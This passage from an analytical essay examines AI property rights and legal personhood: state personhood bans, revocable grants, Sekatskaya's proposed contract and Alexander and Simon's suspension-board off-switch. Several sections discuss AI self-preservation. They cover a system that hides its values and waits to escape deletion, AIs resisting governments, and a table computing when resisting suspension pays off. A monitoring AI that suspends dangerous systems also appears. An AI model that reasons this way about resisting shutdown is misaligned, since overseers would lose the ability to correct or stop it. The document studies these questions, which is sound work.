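Assadi's own discussion of the Cherokees is a warning. President Thomas Jefferson tried to persuade Native Americans to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest without harm. The Cherokees took up farming, but President Andrew Jackson's government still stripped them of their land in the 1830s and sent them west. Assadi blames racist ideology and the government's inability to keep white settlers out. He argues that the decision was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped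 trusting American offers and the wars against them became more costly.

If he is right, breaking the promise had harmful consequences, but they did not prevent it. The people who wanted Cherokee land were not the people who would later pay for the wars. Removal also did not make white Americans fear for their own farms. Georgia gave much of the Cherokees' land to its white citizens by lottery, which created new owners with an interest in defending the expropriation.

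In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the host, Daniel Filan, argues that once someone has broken property rights, others have less reason to respect them. He suggests that each AI system might have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting such a breach. With 100 independent systems, the chance that at least one does so is about 39 per cent. Assadi calls this somewhat concerning and says that AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers. Filan replies that it would have been hard for the United States to police its own president. A human legislature that decided to expropriate AIs would also be hard to police, because it makes the rules that the police enforce.

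Assadi thinks giving AIs property would also encourage research into making them share human aims, because companies would have to build systems willing to hand over wages to cover the cost of training them. As a compromise, he suggests in the interview that a developer might own a share of each system's earnings. That would help pay for development, but it would also give developers a motive to campaign for repeal, because a company entitled to a tenth of a system's earnings could own the system and take everything it produced if the legislature withdrew the rights.

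Older AI systems would be especially vulnerable to having their savings taken. A system that can no longer compete with newer ones has nothing left to sell, so humans would lose no trade with it by taking its savings. Assadi argues that AIs still at work would object, because they too will become obsolete. In a world where only humans vote, their objection would have no effect unless they could enforce it, for example by refusing to work.

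### Property without power

Elites have sometimes extended property rights while keeping political control, as humans would under these proposals. *Why do elites extend property rights* (Langtry, 2024) models why they might. Outsiders will not work hard if they expect the elite to take what they produce, so insecure property leaves the elite with less to take. The elite cannot credibly promise to stop, but they can change their own incentives by admitting more members, because stolen goods must be divided among all members, while a public good such as a road serves everyone at once.

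In an invented society of 100 people, an elite of 10 can either steal the outsiders' goods or spend them on a road. If each of the 90 outsiders has goods worth 1, stealing gives each member of the elite 9. The road is worth 5 per cent of its cost to each person, so building it gives them only 4.5 each, and they steal. If they first admit 10 more people, 80 outsiders remain, and stealing and building both give each member 4. Langtry assumes that the elite build the road when the payoffs are equal. Outsiders can then expect to benefit from their work, and the original elite come out ahead if that work raises the value of each outsider's goods to at least 2.25.

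The argument depends on the elite being unable to expel the newcomers. Langtry assumes that the elite cannot take back property rights, and acknowledges in a footnote that their power to commit comes from this. If the original 10 could expel the newcomers after everyone had worked, each of the 10 could steal goods worth more than 20. The newcomers would foresee this and would not work, so the elite would gain nothing by extending rights.

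Two other features of the model do not carry over to AI systems. In the model, newcomers receive a share of anything the elite steal and may be the ones who decide whether to steal at all, whereas AIs with only private law rights would have no such say. Outsiders in the model can also refuse to work hard. If a company can train an AI system to work just as hard without pay, humans have little economic reason to grant it property.

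Langtry's main example is China. From the late 1970s, the Communist Party let farmers and rural businesses keep more of what they earned, without giving them a competitive vote. The example shows that a government can extend property rights for the sake of growth while keeping its monopoly on power. But Chinese farmers could work less when they had little to gain, and it is uncertain whether AI systems could do the same.

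### A contract with inalienable rights

The newest proposal, from November 2026, goes beyond private law rights. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" between humans and AIs that would make deleting an AI system a crime. Each system would own its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computing power it needs to exist. These property rights would be "unalienable", like a person's right to bodily integrity.

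Sekatskaya argues that humans should accept the contract because control will eventually fail. An AI system that expects humans to delete it for having the wrong values has a reason to hide those values and wait for a chance to escape. A legally secure system would find a violent takeover needlessly risky, and humans would gain from its scientific and economic work. These are stronger reasons for humans to sign the contract than to keep it, because a later government might think control had become easier, or might want the computing power back.

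Calling a right inalienable would not by itself stop a legislature from repealing it. In law, an inalienable right is one that its holder cannot sell or give away. Inalienability could therefore protect an AI system from signing away its own weights in a bad bargain.

The contract might even weaken the incentive that Salib and Goldstein rely on. In their example, humans have something to sell because they own the computers. An AI system that owned enough computing power by right would have less reason to trade. Sekatskaya replies that AIs would still depend on humans for electricity, chips and working institutions, though that dependence could shrink as robots improve.

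Sekatskaya also expects many different AI systems to exist, and to join humans in stopping any one that tried to seize power. The same systems might resist a human government that broke the contract. But then their de facto power would be protecting the right, as parties and unions protect the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's account. Sekatskaya would extend rights gradually as each side proved trustworthy. Salib and Goldstein would grant them well before AI systems become dangerous, as a sign of good faith that requires humans to sacrifice something. At that stage the systems would also be least able to stop humans from taking the rights back.

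## The legal ways to undo an AI system's rights

No country or US state appears to have given AI systems legal rights of their own. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that the law treated AI systems as objects, like cars or dogs, wherever it had ruled on the matter. Some US states have gone further and banned **legal personhood** (the capacity to hold legal rights and duties) for AI. By September 2026, legislators had introduced such bills in twelve states, and four had enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

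### The state bans

Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood in 2022, by 50 votes to 17 in the House and 30 to 5 in the Senate (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill 720*, 2022). The ban also covers animals and environmental elements. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on these bills, traces the early ones mainly to a reaction against campaigns to give legal rights to rivers and other natural features. North Dakota took AI out of its legal definition of "person" in 2023. Tennessee did the same in April 2026. Its wording covers "any type of machine", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

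The most explicit law, Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024), forbids any "governmental entity" to grant AI personhood or recognize it, and defines the term to include the courts and the Legislature. The ban on the Legislature has little force, because an ordinary statute cannot normally stop a later legislature from passing a different one. The ban on courts matters more, since American judges can develop the law through their rulings. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, has asked a Utah court to declare the law unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

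Other bills have stalled. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it apparently did not become law. An Ohio bill would also bar AI systems from marrying, owning property or making decisions for a company. *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that the state was unlikely to regulate AI before its December deadline. A Kentucky legislator proposed another ban in September.

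Any of these legislatures could repeal its ban by a simple majority, just as it could later repeal a grant of rights. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) therefore overstates the force of such laws when it objects that they close the question "permanently" because none expires or requires a later review.

### Who could undo each kind of grant

A statute is only one way to give an AI system some protection. Under US law, the main options differ in who could withdraw that protection.

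| Form of the grant | Who could undo it | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company or its buyer | A management decision |
| Contract between humans | The people who signed it | Their agreement |
| Trust run by humans | Its founder or a court | A reserved power to revoke, or a court order |
| Court ruling | A higher court, or often a legislature | An appeal or a new law |
| Statute | The legislature | Usually a simple majority and the governor's or president's signature |
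| Clause in the US Constitution | Congress and the states, or the Supreme Court | Two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states, or five justices who read it differently |

Company policies are the only protections in the table that AI systems already have. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment allows Anthropic to run an old model again but does not oblige it to. If Anthropic went bankrupt, a buyer might not honour the commitment, and a government could order the weights deleted. In 2021 a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete algorithms it had built from users' pictures.

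Anthropic also announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, Business Standard reported in October 2026. The ban took effect that November. It restricts Anthropic's customers, but Anthropic can change it. No model can sue to enforce either policy, though employees and customers might protest if Anthropic dropped one.

A trust would transfer responsibility for the promise to a human trustee, who could hold money to pay for an AI system's computing, much as trustees already hold money to care for pets. But courts can reduce such trusts. In 2008 a New York judge cut the trust that the hotel owner Leona Helmsley left for her dog from $12 million to $2 million. Pet trust laws do not cover software, and the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, limits many other trusts without a human beneficiary to 21 years. With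 the discount factor of 0.95 from the earlier examples, 21 years of payments are worth 13.2T, compared with 20T for payments that never end.

### Corporate charters after Dartmouth College

Corporations are the most successful non-human legal persons, and for a time the US Constitution made their rights hard to revoke. Under its 1769 royal charter, twelve trustees ran Dartmouth College and chose their own successors. In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature turned the college into a university, raised the number of trustees to 21 and created a board of overseers for the governor to appoint. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college secretary, who had sided with the state and kept the college's records and seal.

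In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court ruled five to one for the trustees. Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law", but he held that the charter was a contract, which the state had inherited from the Crown. The Constitution forbids states from passing laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts", so New Hampshire could not rewrite the charter without the trustees' consent.

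Justice Joseph Story agreed, but noted that a legislature could reserve the power to change a charter when it granted one. States soon did this routinely, first in individual charters and then in general laws and constitutions. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, still reserves the power to amend or repeal its corporation law.

The Court also limited *Dartmouth College*. In 1867, Mississippi sold a company a 25-year charter to run a lottery, then banned lotteries in its next constitution. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Court upheld the ban because no legislature can bargain away its power to protect public health and morals. A state that withdrew AI rights for safety reasons would probably make the same argument.

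A legislature that granted rights to AI systems could copy the reservation clause, and a cautious one surely would. The clause would make it clear to the systems from the start that the promise was revocable. Leaving it out would make a state's grant more believable, but not one from Congress, since the ban on impairing contracts does not apply to Congress.

Even where a state has reserved the power to end a corporation, it cannot simply keep what the corporation owns. In *Greenwood v. Freight Company* (1882), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts repeal a Boston freight railway's charter but said the railway's property and contracts survived for its shareholders and creditors. An AI system that owned itself would have no shareholders, so if a state ended the system's legal existence, there might be nobody left to claim its money.

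### Rivers, lakes and guardians

In March 2017 the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and its tributary the Yamuna to be legal persons. It relied partly on older rulings that Hindu idols can own property, and it named three senior officials to act for the rivers as parents would. The state government appealed, arguing that the rivers cross several states and asking whether the guardians would have to pay the victims of a flood. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling on 7 July. Two of the three guardians worked for the state government, so they were supposed to defend the rivers' new status while their employer was challenging it.

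In February 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, approved a Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which gave the lake the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" and let residents sue on its behalf. Toxic algae, which feed on fertilizer from farms, had left the city without safe tap water for three days in 2014. A farming business challenged the law the day after the vote, and the state joined the challenge. In February 2020 a federal judge struck the law down as too vague, because a farmer could not tell from it how much fertilizer was lawful.

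Before that ruling, in July 2019, Ohio's legislature put a clause in the state budget that denied nature and ecosystems standing, the right to bring a case, in the state's main trial courts. A higher level of government could thus override the rights Toledo's voters had granted, within months of their vote.

Grants of rights to nature have done better where an organized group wanted them. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person by statute in 2017, as part of a settlement with the Māori people of the river. Parliament could repeal the statute by a simple majority, but doing so would break an agreement with people who vote and go to court. Ecuador put rights of nature in its 2008 constitution, and in 2021 its Constitutional Court used them to stop mining in a protected forest. Opponents of such a clause can remove it by replacing the whole constitution instead of amending it. In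 November 2025, President Daniel Noboa asked voters to call an assembly to write a new constitution. Environmental groups opposed the proposal, and about three-fifths of voters rejected it.

Alexander and colleagues argue that when a law makes a river a legal person, the legal person is, strictly speaking, an organization of people with rights and duties concerning the river, and the river itself remains an object. An AI system under a similar law would depend on its guardians, as the Ganges did, although unlike a river it might be able to complain about them.

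### An AI system with a bank account

Suppose a US state lets AI systems own money, and one system saves $1 million. Each of the four forms of reversal could deprive the system of the benefit.

Repeal would end the AI system's right to own the account. The Constitution requires governments to pay for private property they take, but after a repeal the system might not count as an owner who could ask for payment. A legislature could prevent this with a saving clause. Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023) reproduces the one in Idaho's ban, which protects every corporation and other body that the state recognized before July 2022, all of which already had lawyers and lobbyists.

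A new licensing test could leave the right in place but require every AI owner to hold, for example, $5 million in capital. Regulators could have a good reason for such a test. In a paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could divide a risky business among thousands of them, each with too little money to pay for the harm it caused. Zucca concludes that capital requirements for each entity then become much less effective, which would tempt regulators to make them stricter. A test of "safe values" would give officials even more discretion, as Mississippi's understanding clause did, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure an AI system's values.

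Courts could also refuse to hear the system's claims. If its bank froze the account, a judge might dismiss the system's lawsuit for lack of standing, without ruling on who owned the money. The system would then have no way to enforce the statute in court, even though it was still law.

Owners of computing power could take most of the right's value without any change in the law. Suppose the system earns $10,000 a month and pays $4,000 for computing. A provider with no competitors could raise the price to $9,900, leaving the system $100 a month instead of $6,000. The system's position would resemble that of the Chilean tenants who lived on their landlords' estates, except that an AI system that owns no machines cannot exist even briefly outside rented or borrowed ones. Competition between providers would help if the system had the right to move its weights elsewhere.

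### A holder that others can rewrite

Louisiana's registrars could strike a Black voter off the rolls, but that didn't change his views. A developer could retrain an AI system to want less, and the new version might sign away its savings without complaint. A court that relied on the system's consent would find nothing wrong. Elites have used propaganda and threats on people to similar ends, but never with such direct control. Still, a ban on all retraining would be hard to defend, because developers also retrain systems to correct dangerous faults.

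Copying creates a different problem. If a developer makes 1,000 copies of the system, each with the same memories, all of them have some claim to the $1 million. An equal division gives each copy $1,000, and the developer can make more copies tomorrow. Letting only one copy own the account avoids this but gives great power to whoever chooses that copy. With votes, copying threatens other voters instead, and AI Frontiers warns that one company could create huge numbers of digital voters. South Africa's government diluted the Cape's Black vote in 1930 by enfranchising white women, though it could add only people who already existed.

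Deleting an AI system removes the party with the strongest reason to object. When someone unlawfully kills a human being, relatives can usually sue, but an AI system has no relatives, so a law would have to appoint someone to act for it. Deletion may be less final than death if a backup survives, so Anthropic's promise to keep model weights could matter to a later court.

Finally, a legislature could redefine who counts as a rights holder. North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* excluded AI by adding one sentence to the definition of "person" that applies throughout the state's laws. Rights for "certified AI agents" could disappear just as quietly if a regulator changed what it certified, or if a company replaced a certified model with a new version that counted as a different system. Legislators have also excluded groups of people by redefining them, but losing rights through a version change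 has no ordinary human equivalent.

### Fictional persons and legal identity

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as corporations, and can end them. Natural persons, such as human beings, exist independently of the law, which recognizes them by giving them a **legal identity**, usually through a birth certificate. That recognition brings basic rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery.

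Alexander and colleagues tentatively favour recognizing some future AI systems as natural persons to keep the law consistent, while accepting that today's systems can remain objects. They argue that as AI systems become more independent and more like people, courts that treat them as objects will have to strain existing rules on harm, copyright and inheritance. For example, people may want to marry a companion robot or leave it money, which nobody can do with an object.

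If they are right, a legislature that withdrew recognition would be denying a fact rather than taking back something it had granted. This might strengthen an AI system's case before a sympathetic judge, but it would not stop a hostile government. In 2013 the Dominican Republic's constitutional court retroactively reinterpreted the rules on citizenship by birth, going back to 1929, and tens of thousands of people of Haitian descent lost their nationality. An AI system would be in a weaker position than they were, because nobody doubted that they were human, whereas its opponents could deny that it was a person.

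Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that today's kind of artificial neural network is unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would lack the sort of consciousness that personhood requires, partly because such systems work as swarms. Their objection is strong for a chatbot, which may run as very many brief, overlapping conversations with no single lasting self. It is weaker for a robot with its own hardware and memory, which is the sort of case where legal identity makes most sense.

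### An off-switch with a hearing

Several researchers and writers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, have warned that rights for AI would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that the law could grant AI systems rights and still allow people to switch them off. They do not propose rights for current systems or argue that anyone should build systems that would qualify for rights.

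Their solution depends on the difference between suspension and deletion. They assume that an AI person would have a right to "continuity of existence", which deletion would violate but suspension would not, as long as someone saved the system's weights and current state. Suspension would restrict only the system's liberty, and governments already restrict human liberty through quarantine and psychiatric detention.

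The procedure would work roughly as follows:

1. Each AI person registers with the government, names a human or AI agent to represent it, and promises to report any dangerous goals it notices in itself.
2. A separate monitoring AI, which has no rights of its own, suspends a system when it detects set signs of danger.
3. A board of humans and AI persons hears the case while the agent speaks for the suspended system. The board can restore the system, keep it suspended or order retraining.
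4. The board reviews each suspension at regular intervals, and the government may have to justify continuing it.
5. A system that has already caused serious harm faces a trial with a higher standard of proof, and the penalty could include deletion.

Alexander and Simon argue that American courts already have a suitable test for how much of a hearing to require. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the interest a person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest. Suspension takes less from an AI system than deletion does, so a government could justify suspension with weaker evidence of danger.

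They also argue that guaranteeing revival would make systems less likely to resist. The table tests this claim using the earlier discount factor and a future worth 20T to an active system. It assumes that the board reviews each suspension once a year, that any release is permanent, and that a system that resists and fails is deleted.

| Chance of release at each review | Value of accepting suspension | Resistance pays if its chance of success exceeds |
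|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.1T | 90% |
| 10% | 13.1T | 66% |
| 1% | 3.2T | 16% |

With a fair board, a system would accept suspension unless it was almost sure it could escape, but if the board hardly ever releases anyone, even a poor chance of escape is worth taking. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion, and they suggest that the government might have to spend money each year on finding a cure.

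But a suspended system would have less power to enforce a promise than any of the disenfranchised voters in the historical cases. It could not protest, work, or strike, and the officials who had to approve its release would take the blame if it caused harm. Other AI persons might defend it because they could be suspended next, though they would lose their seats on the review board if the law that created those seats were repealed.

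If dangerous systems were rare, even an accurate monitor could suspend more safe systems than dangerous ones. Suppose there are 10,000 AI persons, ten of them dangerous, and the monitor judges 99 per cent of each group correctly. It would suspend about ten dangerous systems and 100 safe ones. Alexander and Simon accept that acting on predicted danger may be the most controversial part of their plan. Retraining is also troubling, because a system that returned with different goals might keep its legal identity but lose what the right was meant to protect. Switching off one machine also does little for safety if the system has already copied itself to others.

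Alexander and Simon see no conflict to resolve for AI systems with only corporate status, because the state can dissolve any corporation it creates. But dissolving a corporation removes only its legal powers, such as holding an account and suing. The AI system could keep running, with fewer reasons to obey the law.
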